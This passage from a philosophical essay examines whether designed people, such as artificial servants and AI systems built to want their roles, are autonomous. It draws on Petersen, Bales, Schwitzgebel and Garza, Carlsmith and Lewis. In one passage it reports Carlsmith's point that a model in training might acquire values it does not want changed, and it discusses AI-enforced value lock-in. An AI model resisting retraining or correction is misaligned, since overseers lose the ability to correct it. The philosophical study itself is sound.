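Mele doubts that the judgements of "untutored subjects" about complicated theoretical matters are worth much. He would rather ask "reflective agnostics", people who have thought carefully about responsibility and remain undecided about compatibilism. Cova replies that responsibility comes from practices that existed before philosophers discussed it and isn't a technical notion, so a theory detached from those practices may no longer concern anything people care about. Cova adds that Mele himself predicts that some agnostics would react differently if Ernie gave money to a homeless shelter instead of poisoning his aunt, much as Cova's participants did. That is some reason to suspect that the same psychology underlies both groups' judgements, though they could give similar answers for different reasons.

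A more damaging objection is that participants may not have been answering the philosophers' question. Pereboom denies only that people are responsible in the basic desert sense, and accepts that blame can be useful in a deterministic world. Someone who agrees that Katie is "morally responsible" may mean that blaming her would do some good. Björnsson and Pereboom make this criticism of Feltz and of Murray and Lombrozo. Latham and Tierney concede that it may apply to their own question about responsibility, but reply that they found the same pattern for free will, which has no such forward-looking meaning in everyday life. Cova asked what Bill *deserves*, which is closer to Pereboom's sense, but people also say that a thief deserves prison when they are thinking of deterrence.

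Participants may also fail to imagine a deterministic world. *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* notes that most people believe in indeterminism before they study the subject and often find descriptions of determinism implausible or even impossible. It adds that their answers may depend more on the moral features of a story than on determinism and that they tend to sound like compatibilists when they judge a specific person. Nearly every story in these experiments is about a specific person who does something striking, often murder. Researchers can exclude participants who reject the set-up, as Latham and Tierney did, but those who remain may not be typical.

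These problems make it unwise to treat the 88 per cent who held Bill responsible as a vote for compatibilism. The surveys are more useful for finding out what prompts an intuition, which people often can't tell by introspection. If a philosopher excuses the businessman and attributes that judgement to determinism, it is relevant that other people excuse him mainly when his coffee is drugged. Similarly, some readers of zygote stories imagine a loss of control that the author has ruled out. But knowing what causes a judgement doesn't show whether it is correct.

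In all these experiments, each participant read only one story. The second premise of the zygote argument is that Ernie's origin makes him no less responsible than Bernie. But nobody in Cova's studies was asked to compare how much blame the designed man and an undesigned counterpart deserved when both had the same thoughts and found the same wallet. People who made that comparison might rate the two men equally, or they might still rate them differently and have to defend the difference.

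## Autonomy of persons created to want their role

Cova's participants mostly judged how much praise or blame Bill deserved. If Fischer is right that a person can be responsible without being autonomous, their answers are little evidence of whether a designed person governs himself. Philosophers have argued about that question most fully in a debate over artificial persons designed to want to serve. An artificial person is a manufactured being, made of metal or flesh, that matters morally as much as an ordinary adult. Philosophers in this debate assume that such beings are possible and ask whether it would be acceptable to make some who love doing our laundry.

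Servants created to want their role are a harder case for autonomy than the designed population, because they look so much like slaves. If these servants can be autonomous, people designed merely to approve of a council presumably can be too.

### The Person-o-Matic

Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, defends making them. The defence uses an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which builds a person to almost any specification when somebody presses a button. The buttons run from the innocent to the alarming:

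- One combines a couple's DNA, much as conception would, and produces an ordinary baby.
- One produces somebody who dislikes tobacco, or who enjoys mathematics or sculpture more than most people do.
- One produces somebody who likes nothing better than making other people happy.
- One produces somebody with a passion for a particular job, such as washing clothes.

Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection might produce human beings with an inborn passion for mathematics or for helping others. Nobody would call these descendants less autonomous than we are. But the Person-o-Matic could build a molecular duplicate of one of them today. If the descendant is autonomous and the duplicate isn't, then autonomy depends on how a person came to exist, even when the two people are exactly alike. Petersen finds that hard to believe. The argument then extends to the launderer, because someone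 with a strong inborn desire to wash clothes seems as free to pursue it as someone with an equally strong inborn desire to sculpt.

The descendant is related to the duplicate as the undesigned twins are to the designed population. This comparison challenges anyone who objects to design as such, but it won't persuade a historicist, who already thinks that Ann and Beth differ in autonomy although their values are now the same. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, accepts part of the historicist's point. The paper's defence covers only people who come into being with their servile desires, and it holds that giving such desires to an existing person who would have rejected them is uncontroversially wrong. That objection applies to rewriting people's values overnight, but not to original design.

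In 2006, Mark Walker objected to making a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, whose highest goal is to look after your children. It hurries from the assembly line to your house and begs to start work. In the passages Petersen quotes, Walker calls it a "happy slave" and says its makers have robbed it of autonomy, the ability to choose a plan for its own life and carry it out.

Petersen replies that slavery means forcing somebody to work against her will, and nobody forces the nanny. The parents don't use her *merely* as a means, which Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids, because she pursues an end of her own while serving theirs, as a shopkeeper does. She can also reflect on her desire and give it up. That might be as hard for her as giving up food or sex is for us, but Gandhi fasted and priests stay celibate. If she left, forcing her to return would be slavery. And if people stopped wearing clothes,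 we would still owe the launderer dirty washing to do.

This answers the charge of force better than it answers Walker's complaint about choosing a life. Gandhi could fast because some things mattered to him more than eating, but a nanny who cares only about Jack and Jill has no reason to leave, even if she is free to.

### A servant with no other wishes

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers exactly this sort of servant and makes its situation as pleasant as possible. Bales's servants are AI systems about as intelligent as human beings. In addition:

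- they have no desires unconnected with serving people;
- serving makes them happy;
- serving never requires them to do anything wrong;
- they could leave at any time, though they never will;
- they came into existence wanting to serve, so nobody overwrote any earlier desires.

Bales argues that creating these servants impairs their autonomy even if they are neither forced to serve nor miserable. The argument relies on two controversial assumptions. The first is that autonomy is relational, meaning that whether a person has it depends partly on her relationships with other people. For instance, it is hard to say what a slave lacks without mentioning the slaveholder. The second is that autonomy depends on a person's history.

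Part of the argument doesn't need the second assumption, because it concerns only what the servant now wants. All the servant's desires derive from other people's. It wants to vacuum because somebody wants a clean room, and to drive because somebody wants to be elsewhere. Bales compares it with a wife in a 1973 paper by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to entertain, and seems to lack self-respect. If governing oneself involves recognising the value of one's own agency, a lack of self-respect makes a person less autonomous. The servant's case is more extreme, since even the most deferential wife keeps some wishes of her own.

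This argument is convincing about a servant that finds out what people want and then wants it too, but much less so about Petersen's launderer, who would happily do washing that nobody needed done. Bales accepts that the point about content applies to beings whose goal is service, and not to those who simply want to do laundry. The argument also doesn't depend on design, because a servant produced by a factory accident with the same borrowed desires would lack self-respect just as much.

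The rest of the argument concerns where a person's values come from. It relies on a condition of procedural independence, which requires that those values develop without too much illegitimate outside influence, such as hypnosis. Everyone's values have outside causes, so the condition can't be applied without a way to tell which causes are illegitimate. Bales considers two ways to do this.

One possible explanation of why the servants lack autonomy draws on Mele's idea of values that a person cannot shed. The servants can't shed the desire to serve, because they have no contrary desires that might start a change. Human beings may also be born with desires they can't shed, such as those for food and warmth, but these are a small part of what we want. A servant with a wide range of other interests might therefore be autonomous too. In a note, Bales adds that on this account makers would also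 impair a being's autonomy by giving it desires unrelated to serving that it couldn't shed.

Bales prefers a different test, on which an influence is illegitimate if it disrespects the person's agency. Only agents can show disrespect, so physical laws and accidents can't impair anyone's autonomy in this way. Makers show disrespect when they direct a person's agency toward the makers' own wishes, as if she were a tool.

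### Whether deliberate selection is enough

Bales denies that a person's autonomy is impaired merely because another agent caused her desires, and doubts that having been designed by a creator god would make any difference. A designed person can probably be autonomous if her maker chooses her goals with her flourishing in mind and leaves her substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it.

According to Bales, Maciej Musiał took a stricter view in 2017, holding that deliberately selecting a being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019) traces this style of argument to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who opposed using genetic selection to improve children. The worry is that design compromises a person's equality as well as her autonomy and makes her a product. For example, a mother who selects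 her daughter's temperament is not her equal in this respect, because the daughter can never make that choice for her.

Musiał's view is hard to accept as a claim about autonomy. It implies that the girl whom engineers made generous for her own good governs herself less than her undesigned twin, although both are equally able to question, resist or outgrow their generosity. Petersen's duplicates are a good reply to Musiał's view.

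Bales holds that a person's autonomy is impaired if she has her desires because they serve her creator's interests, *whatever* those desires are. This view faces some trouble when two people are created with the same desires for different reasons. Suppose a hotelier orders a daughter with a love of hospitality because he needs staff, and a neighbour orders a daughter with the same love because she thinks hospitable people are happy. On Bales's view, only the hotelier's daughter has impaired autonomy. This is easier to believe about autonomy than it would be about blame, since being somebody's instrument may be one way of lacking autonomy. It is harder to believe once the hotelier has died and both women are running their own inns.

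### A fault in the maker

Another diagnosis is that the fault lies with the servant's maker. Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, lists six objections to making servile persons. One, Chomanski's own, is that the programmers show the vice of manipulativeness, meaning they are too ready to arrange other people's choices for them. This can be true even if the servant is autonomous and glad to exist.

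Chomanski compares several ways a professor might turn a student into his intellectual heir. In one, he slips a mind-control pill into her water, overriding capacities and values she developed without him. Designers can't do that to an artificial person, who has no capacities or values before they start. Chomanski therefore thinks design is closer to a case in which the student arrives at university with no idea what career she wants. Over several years, the professor instils in her a love of philosophy and a high tolerance for turgid prose, then steers her into graduate school. Chomanski argues that the professor acts wrongly even though he overrides nothing, but that the law shouldn't punish him. Nor, he argues, should it generally forbid making artificial servants, except perhaps extremely servile ones. The comparison is imperfect because the student arrives with an adult's ability to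 compare philosophy with law or journalism, while a designed person has to form her first opinions with whatever her makers gave her.

Musiał later extended the charge of manipulativeness well beyond servants, to artificial workers who have only a moderate desire to work, have lives outside their jobs and can resign. Their makers still steer them without consulting their reason. Parents can explain and persuade, but a programmer can't explain anything to somebody who doesn't exist yet. Musiał thinks makers can avoid manipulativeness altogether only by giving the new person no inborn desires, or letting a random process choose them, and by making sure that she can change them later. The random process would have to include even a desire to hurt people, because removing it would also steer her. Musiał allows that good reasons can justify some manipulativeness. But a maker who refuses to risk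 creating a sadist doesn't seem manipulative at all, which suggests that Musiał counts too much as excessive steering.

A fault in the maker can occur without a defect in the person made, and vice versa. Suppose a farmer orders a daughter who will never want to leave the farm, but a technician mixes up the samples and she gets an ordinary temperament by chance. The farmer was as manipulative as he could be, but his daughter governs herself as well as anyone. Now suppose a rare accident of heredity gives a boy a mind in which every wish copies one of his brother's. He hardly governs himself, though nobody has wronged him.

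Showing that the designed population's engineers were manipulative would therefore not show that anything was wrong with the people they made. Bales tries to connect the two by arguing that a maker's disrespect makes the influence illegitimate and so damages the resulting person's autonomy. That connection needs its own defence, and the case of the two innkeepers makes it look doubtful.

### Time to try other values

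In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) worry about servants who would cheerfully die for us. Their Robo-Jeeves is a butler who would burn off his legs to make his owner smile and who agrees with all his owner's political views. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves has to do the same. They propose that makers give such beings a proper appreciation of their own worth.

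That proposal doesn't settle their hardest case. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to set off for the sun on a three-day scientific mission that will destroy it. Its makers gave it values that put the mission first, and it will feel intense pleasure as it dissolves. It knows this and gladly endorses it. Sun Probe isn't devoted to anybody in particular, and a human scientist might also think such a mission worth dying for, so it doesn't clearly lack self-respect.

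Schwitzgebel and Garza suspect that the trouble is Sun Probe's history, and they compare it with Second Probe, which begins as a robot child with loving robot parents, goes to robot school, and slowly matures from childish values into a solar scientist. Second Probe makes the same plunge for the same reasons, and may differ from Sun Probe only in its memories. They judge that Second Probe chooses more autonomously because it had years to weigh other ways of living, and that Sun Probe's autonomy is impaired, though not necessarily absent. They conclude that if an AI can reflect on its values as humans can, its makers should give it enough time and experience to explore other values and perhaps adopt them, because providing the ability without the opportunity would be "a teasing half-gift".

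Unlike Sun Probe, Second Probe had a childhood and, as far as the story goes, nobody planned its career. But suppose engineers chose its childhood temperament because robots of that kind usually become solar scientists. It still spent years at school, met robots who cared about other things, and could have come to share their interests. If those years make its choice more autonomous, they do so whether or not anybody hoped for the result. Sun Probe's main deprivation is then that it never had a youth, which is also true of instant agents such as McKenna's Suzie but not of the designed population.

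Years of exploration would be worth little if they could end in only one way. For example, engineers might let children travel and read whatever they liked, but only after making sure that nothing they encountered could affect them.

### Machines as manipulated people

Kane's idea of covert non-constraining control has reappeared in the debate about machines. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, compares intelligent machines with companies, which people commonly hold responsible although nobody thinks a company is conscious. Both can compare options, pursue goals and work with some concept of harm, but Courtenage argues that machines can't be responsible because they don't control their choices in the right way. Designers fix a machine's goals and how it selects the means, since otherwise they couldn't rely on it to achieve their purpose. A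 machine is therefore in the position of a person whose desires somebody else has secretly implanted. Companies don't have this problem because their members have wills of their own, which the founding documents don't determine.

Random choices wouldn't free the machine, because its designers would have put the randomness there. Courtenage also argues that letting the machine rewrite its own program wouldn't help, because it would have to judge every change by standards that came from the original design.

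That last reply applies to people as well as machines. People can revise their values only by relying on other values they already have, and nobody chose the values they began with. For the reply to count against the machine but not against everyone else, Courtenage has to say that it matters that somebody chose the machine's first standards for a purpose. That is a manipulator-focused view, and it has all the difficulties of such views.

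Courtenage concedes that a design might be so general that it leaves a machine free enough to be responsible, and this concession is more useful here than the main argument. For example, a robot's makers might tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, so that it has to learn how from the happy people it meets. Courtenage doesn't say how general a design would have to be.

Engineers who want a contented population can build in approval of a particular council, or they can build in a liking for order and leave people to work out what order requires. Someone with the second design might one day conclude that the council was the main cause of disorder. But generality can't be all that matters, because "Agree with whoever is in power" is also a very general instruction, and it leaves a person hardly any room to think.

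### Would she rather not exist?

Petersen suspects that some people who complain about the launderer's autonomy really mean that washing clothes makes for a poor life, and asks whom pressing the button wrongs. It can't be the launderer, because pressing the sculptor button instead would have created a different person, and she would never have existed. As long as her life is worth living, pressing the launderer button hasn't left her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and its best-known discussion is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

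Petersen admits that this reasoning can have strange implications. In "Rumpelstiltskin", the miller's daughter promises away her first child. Without the promise she wouldn't have married the king and the child would never have been born, yet the promise seems wrong. Petersen allows that it may be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor if the sculptor would have had the better life, but making a launderer in addition to the sculptor only adds a contented person to the world. Petersen argues that if this were wrong, every dolphin birth would make the world a little worse.

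The objection depends on the principle that an act can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off, on balance, than she would otherwise have been. Bales rejects this principle, using two examples. In the first, a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is in the restroom. She may be no worse off, but he still shouldn't have done it, because the choice was hers. In the second, which comes from Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This is wrong even if the child would rather live as a slave than not exist. To explain why, Bales borrows from Doran Smolkin's work the idea that we wrong a person by creating her with a life that lacks some of the central goods of human flourishing, one of which is autonomy.

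The restaurant example refutes the principle, but the woman in it had already ordered, whereas the launderer had made no earlier choice. Kavka's child is a closer parallel, except that the child will presumably hate being a slave. Neither case shows that we wrong somebody by making her want the life she gets. To show that, Bales has to rely on the earlier arguments that such a person lacks autonomy. If those arguments succeed, her makers are not excused by the fact that she would otherwise not exist. Even then, Bales claims only that there are strong reasons against making her, which other reasons might outweigh.

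The engineers of the designed population could appeal to non-identity in their defence, but whoever rewrote people's values overnight could not, because those people already existed. Even for the engineers, non-identity defends only their actions and doesn't show that the people they created are autonomous. A woman may owe her existence to a design that gives her very little control over her own life, and having no complaint against her makers doesn't change that.

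### From serving to approving

The designed population's members want houses, card games and their share of an inheritance, and hardly any of these desires derive from anyone else's. Bales's argument about servants who want only to serve therefore mostly doesn't apply to them. Bales makes a similar point about labradors, which breeders shaped to enjoy fetching but which have plenty of desires that don't depend on what humans want.

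Much depends on the kind of approval the engineers built in. Suppose the council announces that officials will assign trades at twelve instead of fifteen. The tanner's sister likes order and likes people to know early what they will be doing, but she thinks it over and decides that a child of twelve hasn't yet shown what she is good at. Her neighbour comes from a different batch, designed to approve of whatever the council does. The neighbour favours twelve as soon as it is announced, and favours fifteen again when the council changes its mind. In politics she is another Robo-Jeeves, even though she never serves anyone and chooses her own friends and furniture. The argument from self-respect does apply to her politics, and it would apply just as much to an undesigned twin with the same habit.

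Bales's point about the maker's purpose is different because it could distinguish designed people from their twins. If the engineers created people to keep the council in power, supporting the council is a large part of why those people exist, and Bales would probably say that they are less autonomous for it, even if they judge each of the council's decisions for themselves. This objection wouldn't apply if the engineers only wanted their people to have good lives. I doubt that the engineers' purpose can matter this much to the autonomy of people who are otherwise exactly alike, though it matters a great deal to how we should judge the engineers.

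Schwitzgebel and Garza's demand for time to explore other values seems to me the most useful of these ideas for judging a contented population, because it gives us something to look for. Ruth's brother spent ten years in a city before he chose the settlement. If young people under the council can do the same, and most of them come home, it is hard to name an opportunity they have missed. If the council has closed the roads, both the designed people and their undesigned twins have missed one. Opening the roads would help both, regardless of who chose their values.

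## Choosing the values of people who do not yet exist

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis warned that a single generation might use the power to decide what people not yet born will want to rule all later generations. This power is greater than that of a council that closes the roads, which affects people who are already alive.

### Lewis's conditioners

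In a 2024 essay, part of a series about AI and the control of the future, Joe Carlsmith quotes Lewis's argument at length before answering it. Lewis first observes that whenever people learn to control some part of nature, some of them gain power over others. Earlier generations also gain power over later ones, because they shape the world that their successors live in. If one generation, say in the hundredth century, learned to control human nature itself, it could decide what all its successors would value. Lewis calls the few hundred people who would make this decision the conditioners. Their successors might own wonderful machines but would be "weaker, not stronger", because the conditioners would have decided in advance how they would use those machines.

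Parents and teachers have always tried to shape children's values. Lewis thinks the conditioners would have far more power to do this and would recognise nothing that could guide them in using it. He believes in an objective morality, which he calls the Tao, that every culture has roughly grasped. A Roman father who believes it is fitting to die for one's country teaches his son a standard that he himself follows. Lewis compares him to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. He compares a father who doesn't believe it, but finds it useful for his son to believe it, to a poultry-keeper who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about.

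The conditioners are in the poultry-keeper's position. They can't use their sense of duty to decide what values to give people, because they also have to decide whether people will go on having a sense of duty. Once they have set aside every value that is supposed to be objective, Lewis thinks, they will have only their impulses left, mainly the desire for their own pleasure. Nature will then rule the conditioners, and through them everybody else. He concludes that without a belief in objective value there can be no "rule which is not tyranny or an obedience which is not slavery".

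Lewis has two complaints, and one can hold without the other. The first is that the successors are weak because somebody else decided what they would want, which would be true however wise the conditioners were. The second is that nothing guides the conditioners. If the engineers of the designed population sincerely believed in order and had brought up their own children to love it, they would be more like Lewis's grown birds than his poultry-keeper, but the people they designed would be the same.

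### Alice, Bob and the machine

Carlsmith accepts part of the second complaint, that if there is an objective morality, people who stop believing in it might do something dreadful with so much power. But Lewis says almost nothing about what people should do if there isn't one. Giving up a belief may be alarming, but that doesn't make the belief true, and the subjects of a tyrant who wrongly thinks he is obeying the Tao are still not free.

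The complaint also applies to far more people than the conditioners. Without a Tao, the Roman father is a poultry-keeper whatever he teaches, even if he teaches that dying for one's country is foolish. He can't escape the complaint by influencing his son only in ways the boy would endorse, because small children have few settled views. Carlsmith imagines parents wondering whether their child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand who would despise being taught to share, but that question probably has no answer.

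People who doubt the Tao don't have to act on impulse either. They can refuse to make their successors love rocks and suffering because they themselves love joy and don't want a world of suffering. Lewis would object that their love of joy is one of the values in question, so they can't use it to decide. Carlsmith answers that being able to change what they love doesn't stop them from loving it now. This seems right, but it offers little reassurance about what the conditioners will choose, since conditioners who loved obedience could reason the same way.

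Carlsmith's answer to the first complaint uses two imaginary people. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. You can divert the boulder to another button, which will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be very glad to exist. If you do, you have chosen the next person's values, but you haven't overridden any wish of Alice's, as you would if you broke into her house while she slept and altered her brain, because she never existed.

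Suppose that whoever you create will get a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. You choose Bob because you can predict that he will use it to make joy. Lewis would call Bob weak. Carlsmith replies that your freedom in creating Bob doesn't use up any of his. By giving Bob his motives and his powers of reasoning, you create the things that "his freedom is made of". Bob can think for as long as he likes and could make paperclips if he chose to, but he won't, because he loves joy more. Nobody has caged him, held a gun to his head or installed a device that shocks him when he thinks of paperclips.

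Carlsmith also asks you to imagine learning that a powerful being created you because you would end up with values that favour your present goals. You would be as free as before to quit your job or join a circus. Your brain, body and surroundings could be the same as they would have been without this being, and if freedom depends only on those, its plans do not affect your freedom. If instead no choice is free when earlier causes fully explain it, then happy people whom nature produced at random, with no makers or government, would be slaves too, and nobody could blame the conditioners for that.

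### Two defences that work separately

The claim that Bob is free is a hard-line reply to Lewis, and it would apply equally to Ernie. Like Fischer's story about the parents, it starts with someone we already consider free, here the reader, and adds a planner. A reader who excuses Ernie because Diana planned his life will probably excuse Bob too, and may begin to have doubts about the circus case.

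If freedom depends only on a person's present brain, body and surroundings, then Alice is also free the morning after somebody rewrites her values. So this defence can't explain what is wrong with rewriting her. Carlsmith's explanation is that rewriting Alice goes against wishes she already has, whereas Bob had no wishes before you created him. A bypassing theorist can accept this without taking a hard line, and so can an incompatibilist who thinks that neither Alice nor Bob is free.

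Carlsmith admits that it would be hard to build a whole ethics on the distinction, because the distinction treats ending Alice's values as very different from never creating her. It also doesn't identify every tyrant. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a dictator fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. He overrides nobody's earlier values, and his copies are as free as Bob. They are presumably also as glad to exist as Bob is, so gladness can't be what makes creating someone acceptable. Carlsmith adds other requirements. Makers may owe the people they create resources and rights, other people may object to their creation, and the process of choosing should be fair and politically legitimate. A maker could violate any of these requirements and still create people who are perfectly free.

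AI developers sometimes use the distinction in their own defence, saying they are creating a Bob and not brainwashing an Alice. Carlsmith doubts that this describes current methods. Training repeatedly adjusts the connections inside a system, and partway through, the system might acquire values that it doesn't want anyone to change. If the system mattered morally, further training would then put it in Alice's position. Carlsmith does not think that rewriting someone's values is always wrong. He would allow firing a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children, but not firing it at a peaceful neighbour for being too fond of paperclips.

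Makers could also leave people's values to chance, as happened with the undesigned twins. Carlsmith grants that blind causes can't dominate anybody, which is one advantage they have over a dictator. But blind causes also produced smallpox and dementia, and Carlsmith sees no reason in principle to prefer them to careful choice.

### How long a design could last

Lewis was worried about *all* later generations, but engineers who design one generation don't automatically control the next. Suppose the designed people have children in the ordinary way. In each generation, beginning with the first, one in twenty of those who would otherwise approve of the council turns against it, and the descendants of dissenters never return. By the twentieth generation, only about 36 per cent of people would still approve (0.95²⁰).

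Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could prevent this kind of drift. An institution could store many digital copies of a detailed statement of its values and compare them to correct errors. AI systems that don't age or die could run the institution and check their own conduct against the stored statement. They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, provided that its founders can give AI systems the goals they intend and no rival is strong enough to overthrow it. They claim that this would be technically feasible, but don't predict that anyone will do it. Carlsmith, who cites their work, calls this sort of picture "worryingly plausible" but far from guaranteed.

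A population's opinions are harder to preserve than a text, because people respond to famines and to what happens to their brothers. An institution that wanted the designed people to keep approving could rewrite anyone who stopped, but that would be doing to them what the burglar does to Alice. It could also work entirely through original design. Suppose an AI system looks after the designed population and never alters anyone's mind after birth. If the tanner turns against the council, the system leaves him alone, but it ensures that every new child, including his, starts life with the original values. It would continue to do this even if nearly every adult came to hate the council.

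This arrangement is a hard case for Carlsmith's two defences, because nobody loses the values they had and each child is as free as Bob. Yet the adults lack the power most parents and citizens have to change which values are passed on. They can't stop the system from giving their children the original values, no matter how many of them agree that those values were a mistake. They are "weaker, not stronger", as Lewis said, but this is because they can't change course, not because somebody chose their values. Engineers who designed one generation and then stopped intervening would not have weakened anyone in this way.

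A reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay raises a related worry. Bob might be freer if he could find out where his values came from and choose others. But a society that did not suit his new values could slowly weaken them, and an institution that lasted for a million years would have enough time to do so.

### Lewis's God and the standing to blame

A reader might object that Lewis's God is also a conditioner, since on the usual Christian account God made human nature and intends people to love him. Lewis could reply that God does not stand outside morality and act on impulse. That answers only his second complaint, because a planner's goodness does not change the fact that he settled everything. Lewis could also reply that God gave people free will and left their choices open. Theological determinists cannot give this second reply, because they believe that God determines everything that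 happens, including every sin. They also have to explain why God is angry with sinners for sins he determined.

Patrick Todd argues in *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012) that incompatibilism best explains why God could not blame Ernie for a murder that God had scripted. Compatibilists prefer to say that God lacks *standing*, meaning he is in no position to blame Ernie even if Ernie deserves it. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, gives the everyday example of a father who uses drugs and rages at his son for doing the same.

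Todd had tried to rule out this answer. According to King, Todd argues that you lose your standing through involvement in someone's wrongdoing only if your involvement was itself wrong or reduced the other person's freedom. If God's script produces the best possible world, writing it was not wrong, and compatibilists can't say that it reduced Ernie's freedom.

King replies that complicity can be enough without either condition, and gives two examples that don't depend on determinism. In the first, Linus is trying to lose weight and has made promises to his family about it. Charlie, who knows this, takes him to dinner next door to a superb ice cream shop, and Linus gives in. Charlie may have done nothing wrong, since he might have thought Linus needed to face temptation, and Linus was free to resist. But Linus would have reason to resent a scolding from Charlie. In the second, Franklin lends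 Lucy a rifle with every reason to think she will misuse it. He can't then blame her for shooting someone, although he could if she had lied to him.

Todd returned to the question in 2018. *Does God have the moral standing to blame?* argues that involvement matters only when it reveals a kind of hypocrisy. Todd describes two Nazi commanders who each order a soldier to check a fence and sound the alarm if prisoners are escaping. The first wants the prisoners caught. The second secretly opposes the regime, has to send somebody to keep up appearances, and picks the man he thinks most likely to show mercy. When the soldier sounds the alarm, the second commander can blame him and the first can't, although both gave the order. Todd infers that standing to blame requires commitment to the value that the wrongdoer violated. God could hate lying and still include some lies in the best overall script.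 A compatibilist should therefore accept that God may blame the liars, and anyone who finds that absurd should give up compatibilism.

*Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* offers a more convincing diagnosis. In its example, mobsters have kidnapped the children of a psychologist, Jen, and demand that she get somebody to hit her in anger. She insults a patient, George, about his appearance until he slaps her. George could have restrained himself, so he deserves some blame. Jen was arguably justified in provoking him, and she believes in settling conflicts peacefully, but it would still be outrageous for her to have him prosecuted. To blame someone is to take a stand against what he did, and Jen can't do that in good faith when she wanted George to slap her and did all she could to make it happen. Todd's second commander did not want the alarm. If he had chosen the most obedient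 soldier and threatened him with execution, he would have lost his standing too, however much he hated the regime. This explains, without requiring incompatibilism, why God could not blame Ernie even if everyone else could.

### Citing approval that one has produced

The philosophers in this exchange discuss blame, but their arguments suggest a parallel for approval. Suppose a foreign delegation accuses the engineers of making people to suit the council, and the engineers reply that 95 per cent of these people approve of it. The figure is accurate and the approval is sincere, but the reply is still odd coming from the engineers. Perhaps designers lack the standing to cite approval that they produced, just as Jen lacks the standing to blame George.

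Jen's reason does not apply to the engineers, because she would be condemning something she had wanted, and they condemn nothing when they cite their people's approval. They wanted that approval and are still pleased with it, so they are consistent. They are not hypocrites either, unless they privately despise the council. In *Standing to praise*, Telech argues that praise also requires commitment to the value concerned, because someone who praises invites others to share in valuing it. An engineer would therefore have standing to praise his people's loyalty if he were sincere, but not if he were cynical.

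Complicity looks like a more promising reason to deny the engineers the right to cite their people's approval. Todd quotes Paul Russell's remark that a controller "can only praise or blame himself" for how well the person he controls responds to reasons. By similar reasoning, engineers who quote their people are only quoting themselves. But complicity alone would rule out too much. A mother who raised her children to love their village can mention that they are happy there. Her listeners may allow for her influence, but they would hardly tell her that she has no right to mention their happiness.

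We can also test whether the problem is one of standing by asking whether it depends on who is speaking. Jen can't blame George, but his wife can. If approval is poor evidence about the council because somebody designed people to give it, it is poor evidence whoever cites it, and the engineers' standing is irrelevant. The parallel requires a case in which the person who produced a fact can't properly appeal to it but other people can.

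Suppose a man abducts a baby girl and raises her kindly. At six, she loves him and dreads leaving. A judge should consider her feelings when deciding how quickly to move her, and her real parents might ask the judge to do so. Although her feelings are as sincere as any child's, the kidnapper can't cite them as a reason to let him keep her, because he would be using the effects of his wrongdoing to benefit from it.

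This case passes the test, but it supports only a limited version of the parallel. The kidnapper plainly did wrong. If Todd is right that innocent involvement never removes standing, the delegation must first show that the engineers did wrong in making these people, without using the engineers' lack of standing as proof. If King is right, the engineers might lose standing without having done wrong, but then we need to explain why the mother doesn't.

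The engineers' purpose may make the difference. *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* describes a father who makes his children attend a family gathering, knowing they will probably sulk. He can still scold them because their sulking was no part of his plan. Similarly, engineers who only wanted fewer knife fights, and whose people happened to grow up liking the council, can mention that contentment as something they discovered. Engineers who produced the approval so that nobody would object to the council are in a worse position, because they are citing the absence of complaints to answer the delegation's charge that they made people who would not complain.

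That answer would be just as bad from a friend of the engineers, so it is a poor argument whoever gives it. The engineers' standing matters when they ask for something. If the delegation proposes to abolish the council at once, a neighbour can fairly object that this would make a great many people miserable. The engineers can state the same fact, but if they cite it as a reason to leave themselves and their employers in power, they are in much the same position as the kidnapper. The parallel seems to extend no further than this, and it also depends on who is in power. Council members two centuries later who neither ordered the design nor renewed it did not produce anyone's approval, although they benefit from it. But if they instruct an AI system to renew the design in every generation, they are as implicated as the first engineers.

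Nobody produced the undesigned twins' approval for a purpose, so nobody loses the standing to cite it in this way. The two populations therefore differ even if their members are equally free. The tanner's sister also keeps her standing, because she did not design herself. When she tells the delegation that she wants to keep the council, she is not appealing to her own work, as an engineer would be.

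## What the approval of a designed population can show

When the tanner's sister tells the delegation that she wants to keep the council, the delegation still has to decide how her answer matters. Her approval could be evidence that the council governs well. It could be consent, giving the council a right to govern her that it would otherwise lack. Or it could be part of her welfare, because living under a government she likes may be part of what makes her life go well.

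Approval can easily play one of these three roles without the others. A patient who signs a form before an operation gives the surgeon permission, but her signature isn't evidence that the operation is a good idea. A retired inspector's praise for a school is evidence about it, but he can't permit anything there. A boy's love for his dog makes his life better, although it doesn't show that the dog is well trained or authorise anyone to do anything.

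The cases of the referee's mother and Jenni show that a person can be responsible for her approval even when it is neither good evidence nor valid consent. Approval can also count when the person isn't responsible for it. A four-year-old deserves no serious blame, but if she says the soup is too hot, it probably is, and her pleasure in the pudding counts towards her welfare. A hard-liner and an incompatibilist could therefore agree completely about how much the sister's approval should count.

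### Approval as evidence

Approval is evidence that a society is good if people are more likely to approve of a good society than of a bad one. Calling societies good or bad in this way doesn't require objective facts about value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that a sceptic about such facts can replace talk of the correct moral view with talk of the preferences she would have after an ideal process of reflection.

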